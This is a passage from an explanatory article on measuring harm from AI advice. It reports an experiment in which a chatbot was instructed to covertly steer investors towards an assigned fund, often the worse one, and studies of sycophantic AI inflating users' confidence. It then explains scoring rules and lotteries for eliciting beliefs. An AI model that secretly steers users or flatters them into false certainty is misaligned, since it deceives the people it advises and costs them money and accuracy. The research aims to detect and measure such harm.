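Some investors then chose alone, while others first exchanged up to ten messages with a chatbot running on GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model. A random draw determined which fund the chatbot promoted. The researchers instructed it to steer undecided investors subtly and never to reveal that it was committed to one fund. They presented the same chatbot to a further group as the bank's adviser. These investors knew that another participant, playing the bank, would receive a bonus that depended on their choice, but not how large the bonus was or which fund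 triggered it. Human advisers worked under similar terms and earned £2.50 if the investor picked the fund they had to promote.

Without advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better fund. The other groups did as follows.

| Adviser | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot with neutral label | 87.2% | 34.4% |
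| Chatbot with bank label | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Lay person | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Financial professional | 82.2% | 38.4% |

Compared with no advice, the neutrally labelled chatbot raised the share of correct choices by about 24 percentage points when it promoted the better fund and lowered it by 29 when it promoted the worse one. The bank label made no significant difference in either direction, so disclosing a financial interest did not protect investors.

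The "neutral" chatbot was also told to promote a fund, and no group talked to a chatbot without such an instruction. But when Greubel and colleagues asked the model to identify the better fund for 1,000 random values of *x*, it was right 99% of the time. The chatbot that promoted the better fund is therefore a reasonable stand-in for an honest one, and compared with it, the harmful version lowered correct choices by 53 points instead of 29.

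The same technology looks much less harmful when compared with human advisers. When both promoted the worse fund, the share of investors who ended up with the right choice was 14 percentage points lower with the bank's chatbot than with lay advisers. Compared with professionals, the gap for the two chatbot groups combined was about 4 points and not statistically significant, though only 200 investors had a professional adviser. The human comparison also changes several things at once. An AI that rated the transcripts without being told who had written them scored the chatbot's advice 6.2 out of 9 for persuasiveness and the humans' advice 4.7, but investors may also have responded to the AI label itself.

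The 53-point gap comes from the strongest comparison among these figures, because the researchers randomly varied which fund the chatbot promoted to investors in the same sessions. But they ran the different treatments one after another, on different days, and the groups were not perfectly matched. Europeans made up 37% of the investors without advice and 54% of those with lay advisers. This imbalance probably matters little for the main result, since adjusting for such differences changed the estimated harm only from 29 points to 30.

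The dominance standard could wrongly count generosity as a bad decision, since investors may have knowingly given up a few pence by taking the worse fund so that the other participant would get the £2.50 bonus. Generosity is an unlikely explanation for the AI results, because the neutrally labelled chatbot had no human beneficiary and was just as influential as the bank's chatbot. It is harder to rule out for the human advisers.

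The averages also don't show that the harm fell mainly on people who would have chosen well on their own. Among investors with *x* of 67 or more, 87.7% chose correctly without advice, but only 48.4% did after the neutrally labelled chatbot promoted the worse fund. Among those with a smaller *x*, 28.1% chose correctly without advice, which is below the 50% expected from guessing. Greubel and colleagues suggest that people may look for the lowest management fee, which Fund B has whether or not it is the right choice. Bad advice reduced this group's share only to 15.8%, because few of them were choosing correctly anyway, while good advice raised it to 74.4%.

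### What the wrong fund cost

These percentages become money once *G* has an average value. The index grows by a factor of 0.7 × 1.3 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 1.18 per period on average. The first contribution grows for six periods and the last for one, so the average of *G* is

1.18 + 1.18² + 1.18³ + 1.18⁴ + 1.18⁵ + 1.18⁶ ≈ 11.14

The expected loss from choosing the wrong fund is |0.06*x* − 4| × 11.14 ECU. At *x* = 45 that is 1.3 × 11.14 ≈ 14.5 ECU, or 3.6p. At *x* = 100 it is 2 × 11.14 ≈ 22.3 ECU, or 5.6p. The loss is largest at *x* = 15, where it is 8.6p, and at *x* = 67 it is about a twentieth of a penny.

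Not everyone who heard bad advice changed their choice because of it, so the harm per advised person is smaller. The table shows the expected loss multiplied by the overall 29-point shift and, separately, by the shift among investors on the same side of the threshold.

| Amount invested per period | Expected loss from the wrong fund | Harm using the overall shift | Harm using the group's own shift |
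|---|---|---|---|
| 45 ECU | 3.6p | 1.1p | 0.4p (12-point shift) |
| 100 ECU | 5.6p | 1.6p | 2.2p (39-point shift) |

The last column gives the better estimate. The short formula needs care because the overall shift more than doubles the apparent harm to the smaller investor and understates the harm to the larger one.

Either way, bad advice cost people a penny or two at most in these examples. An investor who put in 100 ECU per period and chose correctly could expect about £2.54 from the plan, so the harm was less than 1% of that. With so little at risk, some people may not have bothered to check the chatbot's advice. But the loss was certain for anyone who chose wrongly. At *x* = 100, it ranged from 2.1p if the index fell in every period to 8.3p if it always rose.

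Investors seem to have barely noticed that anything was wrong. Those steered towards the worse fund by the neutrally labelled chatbot rated their satisfaction with the advice at 3.75 out of 5, compared with 4.08 for those it steered towards the better fund.

### "Significant harm" under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act contains a legal test with a similar structure. Article 5(1)(a) bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of distorting people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to "a decision that they would not have otherwise taken", and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change this wording, as the marked-up text in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments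 made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

The word "otherwise" implies a baseline, but the Act does not specify one. In discussing deceptive chatbots, the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* refer to behaviour that would not have happened without exposure to the AI interaction or to the deceptive content. Removing the whole interaction gives the no-advice baseline, while removing only the deception gives something closer to an honest chatbot. In the fund experiment, the shift is 29 points or 53, depending on which baseline is used. Even a large shift would not show that the ban applies, because the ban does not cover lawful persuasion.

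Laboratory evidence falls well short of the requirement of significant harm. The guidelines list physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, and suggest weighing its severity, its cumulative effects, the number of people affected, their vulnerability, and how lasting or reversible it is. They state that the effects on individuals must be material and significant in every case. If 10 million users lost 1.6p each, the total would be £160,000, but no user would have suffered a significant loss.

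Research ethics keep the harm in experiments far below the scale that the law addresses. The investors in Greubel and colleagues' experiment received a £2.50 participation fee, and a wrong choice reduced their bonus once, by a few pence. An experiment like this can provide evidence that a chatbot changes decisions for the worse, but evidence of how severe the harm is has to come from other sources.

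One way to bridge the gap is to project the same mistake onto a real investment. In an invented example, someone saves £2,400 at the end of each year for 30 years. They will have about £159,000 if their fund grows by 5% a year after fees, but about £146,000 if a chatbot talks them into an otherwise identical fund that grows by 4.5% because its fees are higher. A loss of £13,000 could plausibly count as significant, and the Act covers harm that is reasonably likely as well as harm that has occurred. But the projection assumes that the chatbot would be as persuasive with £13,000 at stake as it was with 5p, which the experiment did not test.

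There is little enforcement practice to show where the threshold lies. The ban became enforceable on 2 August 2025, and no authority had announced enforcement action under it by early 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

Financial regulation can apply to much smaller losses. Greubel and colleagues explain that a chatbot that uses an investor's circumstances to recommend a particular fund would generally be giving investment advice under EU law, and the firm behind it would have to act in the client's best interests. The US securities regulator has said that a broker who recommends the more expensive of two otherwise equal products to a retail customer is not acting in the customer's best interest. This is close to the dominance standard and does not require a significant loss. Greubel and colleagues propose making the check explicit by barring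 firms from recommending a dominated product unless they document something about the client that reverses the ranking.

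## Paying for accurate probabilities with scoring rules

Advice can change how sure people are without changing what they choose. Suppose Dana puts the venture's chance of success at 60% before a flattering chat and 80% after it. She invests either way, so a record of her choices shows no effect, although she may put in more money next time or skip a second opinion. A researcher can detect the change by asking her for the probability and paying her according to its accuracy.

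Several studies suggest that AI can raise confidence without improving accuracy. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, asked 557 people to work out the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6, which was that all three numbers are even. In each of three rounds, participants saw a sequence, guessed the rule and rated the chance that they were right. Among those who worked with an ordinary chatbot, the average rating rose by 5.4 points, and 5.9% found the rule. Among those who saw random sequences of even numbers, the average rating fell by 56.8 points, and 29.5% found the rule.

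*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) found a larger gap between confidence and accuracy. Participants answered questions about small visual details in films, and the AI nearly always got these questions wrong. Without AI, 28% of responses were correct and average confidence was 29.6 out of 100. With AI available, 10% were correct and average confidence was 75.9.

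These ratings were unpaid, and confidence can rise for reasons other than sycophancy. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), confidence rose by an average of 0.38 points on a five-point scale after a chat, and the rise did not differ significantly between more and less sycophantic chatbots.

Conlon and Schwardmann also left their confidence questions unpaid, because most of the decisions they studied were partly matters of taste, with no right answer to check. They did pay participants $0.25 for guessing what others had chosen to within five percentage points.

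### The quadratic rule

A participant believes an event has probability *p* and reports *q*. A scoring rule is proper if a participant who cares only about the average payment can do no better than to report *q* = *p*. It is strictly proper if every other report earns less on average.

The quadratic rule is the most common. Schotter and Trevino trace it to Brier, who proposed it in 1950 to encourage weather forecasters to give honest opinions. As a share of the prize, it pays

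1 − (1 − *q*)² if the event occurs

1 − *q*² if it does not

With a $10 prize, a report of 60% earns Dana $8.40 if the venture succeeds and $6.40 if it fails. Weighting the two payments by her belief gives the share of the prize that she can expect:

*p*[1 − (1 − *q*)²] + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*²) = 1 − *p* + 2*pq* − *q*²

The slope of this expression as *q* increases is 2*p* − 2*q*. It is positive while the report is below the belief and negative once the report is above it, so the best report is *q* = *p*. The truth earns 1 − *p* + *p*², and the cost of any other report is the difference:

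(1 − *p* + *p*²) − (1 − *p* + 2*pq* − *q*²) = (*q* − *p*)²

A report that is 10 points off therefore costs 1% of the prize on average, and one that is 30 points off costs 9%.

### A rule with no limit and a rule that fails

The logarithmic rule pays the natural logarithm of the probability the participant gave to the actual outcome, ln *q* if the event occurs and ln(1 − *q*) if it does not. The linear rule pays that probability itself, *q* or 1 − *q*. The table shows the average score for someone who believes the event is 60% likely.

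| Report | Quadratic | Logarithmic | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.69 | 0.50 |
| 60% | 0.76 | −0.67 | 0.52 |
| 80% | 0.72 | −0.78 | 0.56 |
| 100% | 0.60 | minus infinity | 0.60 |

The logarithmic rule is strictly proper, and with more than two outcomes it conveniently depends only on the probability given to the one that happened. But its penalty has no limit. A participant loses 4.6 points if an event they rated at 1% happens, 6.9 if they rated it at 0.1%, and an infinite amount if they rated it at zero. No experimenter can collect an infinite penalty, so in practice the rule needs a floor, and Schlag and colleagues point out that it is then no longer strictly proper. Suppose the payment is $10 plus $2 times the logarithm, but never less than zero. Anyone who is more than about 98.2% sure then maximizes their expected payment by claiming 100%. This is awkward in a study of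 flattery, because flattery may push people towards certainty.

Dana earned 10 cents per percentage point under the linear rule, which rewarded her for exaggerating. The expected score is 1 − *p* + (2*p* − 1)*q*, which rises with the report *q* up to 100% whenever the belief *p* is above one half. Someone who is 51% sure and someone who is 99% sure therefore both maximize their expected score by reporting 100%.

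People do not always learn to exploit the linear rule at once. Schotter and Trevino describe an experiment by Nelson and Bessler (1989) in which people made 40 forecasts under either the linear or the quadratic rule. Their reports did not differ significantly in the first 15 rounds but did later. Schotter and Trevino also describe an experiment by Palfrey and Wang (2009) in which the linear rule produced more extreme and less accurate forecasts than either proper rule. In a long study of AI advice, participants who slowly learned to exploit a linear rule would look just like participants whom the chatbot had made overconfident.

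### Scoring confidence before and after a chat

To apply the quadratic rule to AI advice, a researcher can ask questions with known answers. Participants answer, state the chance that they are right, talk to the chatbot, revise their answer if they wish, and state the chance again. The researcher then pays for one of the two reports, chosen at random. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) used a similar sequence. Participants stated a belief about the age of a person in a photo, saw an AI recommendation and could then revise their belief. One randomly selected report determined their chance of a $6 bonus. The instructions said only that truthful reports gave the best chance of winning, because earlier research had found that detailed explanations of the payment rule can increase misreporting.

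In an invented example, 100 people answer a hard question and 50 get it right, so the true hit rate, *h*, is 0.5. Before the chat, everyone reports a 60% chance of being right. A chatbot then flatters their reasoning, and everyone reports 80% without changing their answer. By the same algebra as before, with the hit rate in place of the belief, the expected loss from reporting *q* instead of a perfectly calibrated probability is (*q* − *h*)².

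| | Report | Payment if right | Payment if wrong | Average payment | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the chat | 0.6 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.01 |
| After the chat | 0.8 | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.66 | 0.09 |

With a $10 prize, the loss rises from 10 cents to 90 cents. Everyone in the example reported what they believed, but the chat had made their beliefs less accurate. To count the extra 80 cents as harm from flattery, the researcher also has to show that reports would have stayed at 60% in the comparison condition, such as a chat with a less sycophantic version of the chatbot.

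The researcher should calculate the loss for each report and then average the losses, because the average report can hide large errors. If half the participants had reported 60% after the chat and half had reported 100%, the average would still be 80%, but the expected loss would be (0.01 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.13.

The same formula gives a rough idea of how much overconfidence could have cost participants in the film experiment. If the confidence ratings were probabilities, average confidence would exceed the hit rate by about 2 percentage points without AI and 66 with it. Under the quadratic rule, a 66-point gap costs at least 0.66² ≈ 0.44 of the prize. This is only an illustration, because Marcoccia and colleagues asked "How confident are you about your answer?" rather than for a probability. Their hit rate also counts "I don't know" as not correct.

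### Lost calibration and lost accuracy

Advice can lower people's scores by worsening their calibration, which is how closely their confidence matches how often they are right. It can also lower scores by leading people to wrong answers, which reduces their accuracy. The score alone does not distinguish these two effects, and it can improve even when accuracy falls.

The amount by which the quadratic score falls short of the full prize is the squared error of the report, also known as the Brier score. If everyone gives the same report, its average is

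*h*(1 − *h*) + (*q* − *h*)²

The first term is the error that remains even if everyone reports the true hit rate, and the second is the calibration loss. The first two rows of the table are the example above, and the other two show what might have happened if the chatbot had talked some people out of the right answer.

| | Hit rate | Report | *h*(1 − *h*) | Calibration loss | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
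| Before the chat | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Flattered | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.34 |
| Misled, equally confident | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Misled, but aware of it | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.21 |

The people in the last row get 20 fewer answers right per 100 than they did before the chat, yet they have the lowest total error because they know how often they are wrong. A researcher who looked only at the total would conclude that the chatbot had helped them. Researchers therefore need to report the hit rate separately, and preferably pay participants for it separately too.

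Real participants give many different reports. The usual method, which *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) credits to work by Winkler and Murphy in 1968 and Murphy in 1973, groups the answers by the probability reported and splits the average error into three parts:

average error = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

Calibration error is the average squared gap between each report and the hit rate among answers with that report. Resolution measures how much those hit rates vary around the overall hit rate, so it is high when people are more confident about the answers they get right. Uncertainty is *h*(1 − *h*), where *h* is the overall hit rate.

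A researcher can compute calibration error, resolution and uncertainty by scoring the data three times, following an approach set out in *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (2023). The first pass uses the actual reports, the second replaces each report with the hit rate of its group, and the third replaces every report with the overall hit rate. Calibration error is the first pass's error minus the second's, resolution is the third's minus the second's, and uncertainty is the third's error alone.

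Small groups of answers make calibration look worse than it is. With *n* independent answers in a group and a hit rate of *h*, chance adds about *h*(1 − *h*)/*n* to the measured calibration error. At a hit rate of 0.5 and 25 answers, that is 0.01, as large as the entire loss before the chat in the example. The measured error also depends on how the researcher groups similar reports. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020) proposes a method called CORP, in which an algorithm forms the groups, so researchers cannot choose the grouping that suits them. CORP does not remove the error added by chance, so it is best to compare conditions with similar numbers of answers.

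*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) reports an experiment in which little changed except calibration. Three hundred novices judged the probability that white blood cells in images were cancerous. They first practised with an AI that was right 94% of the time. Some saw the AI's original probabilities, which were too cautious for its accuracy, some saw more confident probabilities that matched its accuracy, and some saw only its verdicts. In the last phase, they worked without the AI, and their Brier score determined their chance of a $4 bonus.

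Calibration error fell from 0.063 to 0.041 among participants who had seen the cautious probabilities and barely changed in the other groups. The share of cells classified correctly rose by about three or four percentage points in every group, and the groups' gains in resolution did not clearly differ. AI exposure improved calibration here, but the same measurements would detect a chatbot that made it worse. The design also avoids the problem in the last row of the previous table, because participants judged the cells rather than their own answers. Half the cells were cancerous regardless of those judgments, so the uncertainty term could not change.

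### When it pays to be wrong

Another problem is that a participant who is paid for accurately reporting the probability that their own answer is right can deliberately give a wrong answer and then correctly report that it is wrong. *Nondistortionary belief elicitation* (Pęski and Stewart, 2025) analyses this problem.

Suppose a right answer pays $2 and the quadratic rule pays up to $10 for the reported probability. Someone whose best answer has a 50% chance of being right can expect 0.5 × $2 + 0.75 × $10 = $8.50 if they give that answer and report 50%. If they instead pick an obviously wrong answer and report 0%, they get $10 for certain. For someone who cares only about the average payment, deliberately answering wrong has no advantage if a right answer pays at least as much as the maximum scoring payment. In this example, if a right answer paid $10 instead of $2, the honest response would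 have an expected payment of $12.50.

Some questions about confidence have no such remedy. Pęski and Stewart show that if a participant reports only the chance of scoring above some cutoff on a test of several questions, no payment rule can get an honest report of that chance without distorting the answers to the test. Asking Dana about the venture is simpler than asking about her decision, because she cannot influence whether the venture succeeds. The hedging problem remains, since she could still use the forecast to insure her investment.

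### How risk aversion hides overconfidence

The proof that truthful reporting is optimal applies to participants who care only about their average payment. Many people are risk averse, and the quadratic rule gives them an incentive to report less extreme probabilities than they believe.

Suppose Dana believes success is 80% likely and values a payment by its square root, a standard way to model moderate risk aversion. She chooses *q* to maximise

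0.8 × √[1 − (1 − *q*)²] + 0.2 × √(1 − *q*²)

Setting the slope to zero gives, for any belief *p*,

*p* / (1 − *p*) = [*q* / (1 − *q*)]^1.5 × √[(2 − *q*) / (1 + *q*)]

At *p* = 0.8, the left side is 4 and the solution is *q* ≈ 0.737. With a $10 prize, an honest report would pay her $9.60 or $3.60, while a report of 0.737 would pay $9.31 or $4.57. She gives up 4 cents on average to raise the worse payment by 97 cents. The average loss is small because the penalty, (*q* − *p*)², is tiny when *q* is close to *p*.

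Participants' reported probabilities shift towards 50%, where the payment is the same whatever happens. The hit rate in the chatbot example was also 50%, so the shift makes the participants look better calibrated than they are.

| | Belief | Best report | Loss calculated from beliefs | Loss calculated from reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the chat | 0.6 | 0.575 | 0.010 | 0.006 |
| After the chat | 0.8 | 0.737 | 0.090 | 0.056 |
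| Increase | 0.2 | 0.162 | 0.080 | 0.050 |

More than a third of the damage to beliefs does not appear in the reports. The payment records are correct, since cautious reports do lose participants less money, but they don't show that participants' beliefs changed equally little. In a related point about tests of scoring rules, Schlag and colleagues note that when people are overconfident, risk aversion can bias their reports toward the true frequencies and away from their beliefs.

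Risk aversion does not always make the harm look smaller. If a good adviser raised both beliefs and the hit rate to 80%, participants would report about 74% and look underconfident. The chatbot might also make people more willing to take risks without changing their beliefs, and their reports would then move away from 50% as if they had become more confident. If the chatbot doesn't change risk attitudes, random assignment keeps those attitudes similar across groups. The difference in reports then has the same direction as the difference in beliefs, because higher beliefs still produce higher reports.

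It is uncertain how large the distortion is in practice. Schotter and Trevino describe an experiment by Armantier and Treich (2013) on 30 events with known probabilities, in which participants reported probabilities that were too high for events below 50% and too low for events above 50%, as the theory predicts. But they also cite Offerman and Sonnemans (2004), who found minimal bias and whose participants were just as accurate when paid a flat fee as when paid under the quadratic rule.

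One remedy is to measure each person's distortion first. If someone reports 74% for a dice roll with a known 80% chance, the researcher can read a later report of 74% as a belief of 80%. Offerman and colleagues proposed this in 2009, but Schlag and colleagues note that it does not work for people who report 50% for a range of middle probabilities, as many did.

### Rules designed for risk-averse people

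A researcher who knows exactly how a participant values money can build the correction into the payment. For someone with square-root utility, the researcher can pay the square of the quadratic score. The participant's utility then equals the original score, so reporting truthfully is optimal again. The same payment badly distorts the reports of anyone who values money differently. For example, a person who cares only about the average payment and believes 60% does best by reporting 80%, which is the same shift that the flattering chatbot produced.

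Liu and Saona (2026), in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, develop such corrections for people with exponential utility, who value a payment *z* at −e^(−θ*z*), where a higher θ means more risk aversion. They show how to construct every rule that is proper for a given θ, and look for the one that gives people the strongest incentive to put effort into research before they report, while keeping payments within fixed limits.

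To use their results, a researcher has to know that exponential utility describes the participant and know the participant's θ. The optimal rule also requires the participant's prior, the probability they hold before doing any research. In an online experiment with hundreds of strangers, the researcher usually knows none of these, and a single θ would not fit everyone.

The optimal rule that Liu and Saona construct for two outcomes is also only weakly proper. No report has a higher expected payment than the truth, but all reports on the same side of the prior earn the same. If Dana's prior were 50%, she would earn the same for reporting 60% or 80%, so the rule would give her no reason to reveal the change in her confidence.

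Liu and Saona also ask which scoring rules remain proper for every degree of risk aversion. Leaving aside reports of complete certainty, the only such rules whose payments depend on the report pay one fixed amount if the outcome the participant called more likely occurs and a smaller fixed amount if it does not. With these rules, researchers learn only whether a participant's belief is above or below 50%. To learn the exact probability without knowing participants' risk attitudes, researchers can use the score to set the chance of winning a fixed prize, as the binarized scoring rule does.

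## Using lottery prizes and price lists to allow for risk attitudes

Risk-averse people no longer have a reason to shift their reports towards 50% if the only possible payments are a fixed prize or nothing, and the report affects only the chance of winning.

### Why paying in chances works

Suppose the prize is $10 and Dana's overall chance of winning it is *P*. If *u*(10) is the value she puts on $10 and *u*(0) the value she puts on nothing, the lottery is worth

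*P* × *u*(10) + (1 − *P*) × *u*(0) = *u*(0) + *P* × [*u*(10) − *u*(0)]

The term in square brackets is a fixed positive number for anyone who would rather have $10 than nothing, so a higher *P* is always better. Risk aversion concerns how people value amounts between $0 and $10, which nobody can receive here. The term is 3.16 for someone with square-root utility and 10 for someone who cares only about the average payment, but both prefer whichever lottery has the higher *P*. The researcher then needs only a rule that makes *P* highest when the participant reports truthfully.

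Economists usually credit the idea to Roth and Malouf, who in 1979 had people bargain over lottery tickets instead of money. Healy's lecture slides trace it back to the statistician Leonard Savage's 1954 book and to Cedric Smith in 1961, through Savage's 1971 article on eliciting probabilities.

### The binarized scoring rule

Hossain and Okui (2013), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule*, turned the idea into a general method for paying for beliefs. With the quadratic rule and a $10 prize, it works like this:

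1. Dana reports an 80% chance that the venture will succeed, so *q* = 0.8.
2. The experimenter checks what happened and squares the error in her report. The result is (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if the venture succeeded and 0.8² = 0.64 if it failed.
3. A computer draws a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely.
4. Dana wins the $10 if the random number is larger than the squared error, and otherwise gets nothing.

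Dana therefore has a 96% chance of winning if the venture succeeds and a 36% chance if it fails. If she believes that success is 80% likely, her overall chance is 0.8 × 96% + 0.2 × 36% = 84%. By the same algebra as for the money version, any other report lowers this chance by (*q* − *p*)². When the quadratic rule paid in money, Dana's best report with square-root utility was 73.7%. Under the binarized rule, that report would cut her chance of winning to 83.6% with no offsetting benefit.

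Experimenters can produce the same chances of winning without squaring anything by drawing two random numbers. If the event happens, the participant wins when the report is above the smaller number. If it does not happen, the participant wins when the report is below the larger one. With a report of 0.8, for example, both numbers exceed the report 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time, so the participant again has a 96% chance of winning if the event happens.

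Hossain and Okui found that participants' reports were closer to the true probabilities under their rule than under the quadratic rule paid in money.

### Matching probabilities and price lists

A person's matching probability for an event is the known chance of winning a prize that they find as attractive as winning the same prize if the event occurs. If Dana is indifferent between "$10 if the chatbot's answer is correct" and "$10 with a 74% chance", her matching probability is 74%. Both options offer the same $10, so her attitude to risk does not affect her matching probability.

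In a mechanism that the economist Edi Karni analysed in 2009, the participant states this number and a computer draws another, *r*, between 0 and 100. If *r* is higher than the stated number, the participant gets the prize with a chance of *r*%. Otherwise they get the prize if the chatbot's answer is correct. A false report can lower the participant's chance of the prize, as they judge it, but can't raise it. Suppose Dana thinks the chatbot's answer has a 74% chance of being correct. If she says 84% and *r* is 80, she has to rely on the chatbot when she could have had an 80% chance. If she says 64% and *r* is 70, she gets a 70% chance when relying on the chatbot would have given her 74%.

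Many participants find this hard to follow. Healy (2020), in *Explaining the BDM—or Any Random Binary Choice Elicitation Mechanism—to Subjects*, recommends presenting it as a price list, an ordered table of simple choices. ("BDM" stands for Becker, DeGroot and Marschak, who published a similar method for valuing goods in 1964.) A full list has 100 rows, and these are six of them:

| Row | Option A | Option B | Choice of someone whose matching probability is 74% |
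|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $10 if the chatbot's answer is correct | $10 with a 10% chance | A |
| 50 | $10 if the chatbot's answer is correct | $10 with a 50% chance | A |
| 70 | $10 if the chatbot's answer is correct | $10 with a 70% chance | A |
| 74 | $10 if the chatbot's answer is correct | $10 with a 74% chance | Either |
| 80 | $10 if the chatbot's answer is correct | $10 with an 80% chance | B |
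| 100 | $10 if the chatbot's answer is correct | $10 for certain | B |

The computer picks one row at random and gives the participant whatever they chose in that row. Participants can state the percentage at which they would switch from A to B, and the software can fill in all 100 choices for them.

The list also discourages participants from answering wrongly on purpose. The binarized quadratic rule rewards this just as the money version does, since a half-sure participant who deliberately answers wrongly and reports 0% raises their chance of winning from 75% to 100%. Under the list, a truthful participant's chance is about ½(1 + *p*²), which is 62.5% for someone who is half-sure and only 50% for someone who has deliberately answered wrongly. Pęski and Stewart make the general point that this mechanism is worth more to participants the more strongly they believe the statement is true. When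 the statement is "my answer is correct", participants therefore do best by answering as well as they can.

### Assumptions that remain

Both methods assume that the prize is worth the same to the participant whether or not the event happens, which *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) calls state-independence. This assumption can fail when people care about the event itself. *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters* (Benoît, Dubra and Romagnoli, 2020) discusses evidence from psychology that people prefer bets on their own ability to equivalent random bets. Someone who believes their answer has a 70% chance of being right might therefore turn down a lottery with a 75% chance of winning to bet on themselves, and the researcher would record overconfidence. This is a particular worry when studying sycophancy, because flattery might make betting on oneself more enjoyable without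 changing the belief. Bets on "the chatbot's answer is correct" are less prone to this problem than bets on "my answer is correct".

The experimenter must also be able to show participants, before the session ends, whether the event happened.

The binarized rule also assumes that participants combine a private belief (80% and 20%) with the stated chances of winning (96% and 36%) and treat the result like a simple 84% lottery. Healy notes that the experimental evidence on whether people do this is mostly negative, though Hossain and Okui's results are an exception. The price list needs only the weaker assumption that people do not choose a set of options that leaves them worse off whichever row the computer picks. Anyone who satisfies the binarized rule's assumption also satisfies this one.

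Answers to the list can still misstate what people believe. Some people dislike bets with unknown odds, which might lead someone who believes that the chatbot is 74% likely to be right to switch to the lottery at 65%. Researchers can detect this by also asking about the opposite statement. If the same person switches at 17% for "the chatbot's answer is wrong", the two figures add up to 82%, and the missing 18 points suggest a distaste for unknown odds. People may also treat the list as one decision instead of separate choices. Healy describes an experiment, run with Alexander Brown, in which people answered untruthfully when they saw the whole list on one screen but truthfully when each row had its own screen. The single-screen answers were still right on average.

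### An experiment in which explaining the payment made reports worse

Whether participants respond to these incentives as the theory predicts is a separate matter. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested the binarized rule on undergraduates in Pittsburgh. In each of ten rounds, a random draw selected either a red urn or a blue urn. The screen stated the chance of red, which was 20%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 80%, and participants reported how likely they thought red was, with an $8 prize at stake. They could get this right by copying the number on the screen. (They then made two harder guesses after seeing balls from the selected urn.)

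Every participant read that accurate reporting would give them the best chance of the prize. Four groups of about 60 people differed in what else they learned about the payment, and Danz and colleagues later added a fifth group. The table shows how often participants reported something other than the stated chance.

| Group | What participants learned about the payment | False reports, all rounds | False reports when the stated chance was not 50% | Reports that moved towards 50%, same rounds |
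|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | The procedure, the chances of winning for each possible report, and feedback after each round | 41.5% | 52.8% | 28.3% |
| Calculator | The same, plus a tool for working out the overall chance of winning | 32.5% | 39.8% | 16.9% |
| No information | Only the prize and the statement that accuracy pays best | 21.7% | 20.3% | 5.8% |
| Feedback, first two rounds | As "no information", plus the chance of winning they had earned, shown after each round | 21.7% | 20.0% | 3.1% |
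| Feedback, last two rounds | The same | 34.2% | 40.6% | 8.7% |
| Description | The prize, the statement and the procedure with two random numbers, but no chances | 24.5% | 27.8% | 10.8% |

Participants who saw all the details gave nearly twice as many false reports as those who saw none. Of those who saw the details, 85% misreported at least once, compared with 50% of those who saw none. False reports from participants who saw the details were off by an average of 17 percentage points.

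The pull towards 50% is clearest in the comparison between these two groups. In the group without the details, 5.8% of reports moved towards 50%, compared with 28.3% in the group with them. The share that moved towards the nearer extreme differed less, at 10.8% without the details and 17.2% with them, and that difference could be due to chance. The feedback group is weaker evidence. Its false reports increased as people learned how the payment worked, but in the last two rounds 27.5% of reports in the off-centre cases moved towards the nearer extreme and only 8.7% towards 50%.

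Risk aversion doesn't seem to explain the distortion, because Danz and colleagues measured participants' risk attitudes separately and found that they did not predict who misreported. The calculator helped somewhat, which suggests that trouble combining the chances was part of the cause. Danz and colleagues roughly estimate that, in the off-centre cases, this difficulty accounted for 25% of the information group's false reports, other features of the incentives for 37% and the task itself for 38%. Some participants wrote that they had chosen 50% because it gave them a 75% chance of the prize whichever urn came up.

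### How little a false report costs

Those participants gave up less than one might expect. The next table shows the chances of winning for someone who knows that red is 80% likely. The last column is the overall chance multiplied by the $8 prize.

| Report | Chance of winning if red | Chance of winning if blue | Overall chance | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 80% | $6.40 |
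| 90% | 99% | 19% | 83% | $6.64 |
| 80% | 96% | 36% | 84% | $6.72 |
| 70% | 91% | 51% | 83% | $6.64 |
| 60% | 84% | 64% | 80% | $6.40 |
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% | $6.00 |

Reporting 70% instead of 80% lowers a participant's overall chance of winning from 84% to 83%, an average loss of 8 cents, but raises their chance of winning if the urn is blue from 36% to 51%. This can easily appeal to participants who are uneasy about the urn being blue or who don't work out the overall chance.

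A price list has even flatter incentives. A false report lowers the chance of winning by ½(*q* − *p*)², half as much as under the binarized rule, so the same 10-point error would cost about 4 cents. If lists still produce better reports, the reason must be that people find the individual choices easier.

Danz and colleagues also tested the incentives without asking about beliefs. They showed 162 people 11 pairs of lottery tickets, each with a red ticket and a blue one, that offered the same chances as the binarized rule. Participants knew that the red ticket had a 20% chance of counting in one decision and a 30% chance in the other. In the 20% decision, 50.6% of people chose a pair with more equal chances than the best pair and 19.8% chose a more lopsided one, so at most 30% chose the best pair. In the 30% decision, at most 43% chose it. This shows that the payments alone do not lead most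 people to the truthful option. It doesn't show that people ignore advice that one pair is best, because participants weren't given any.

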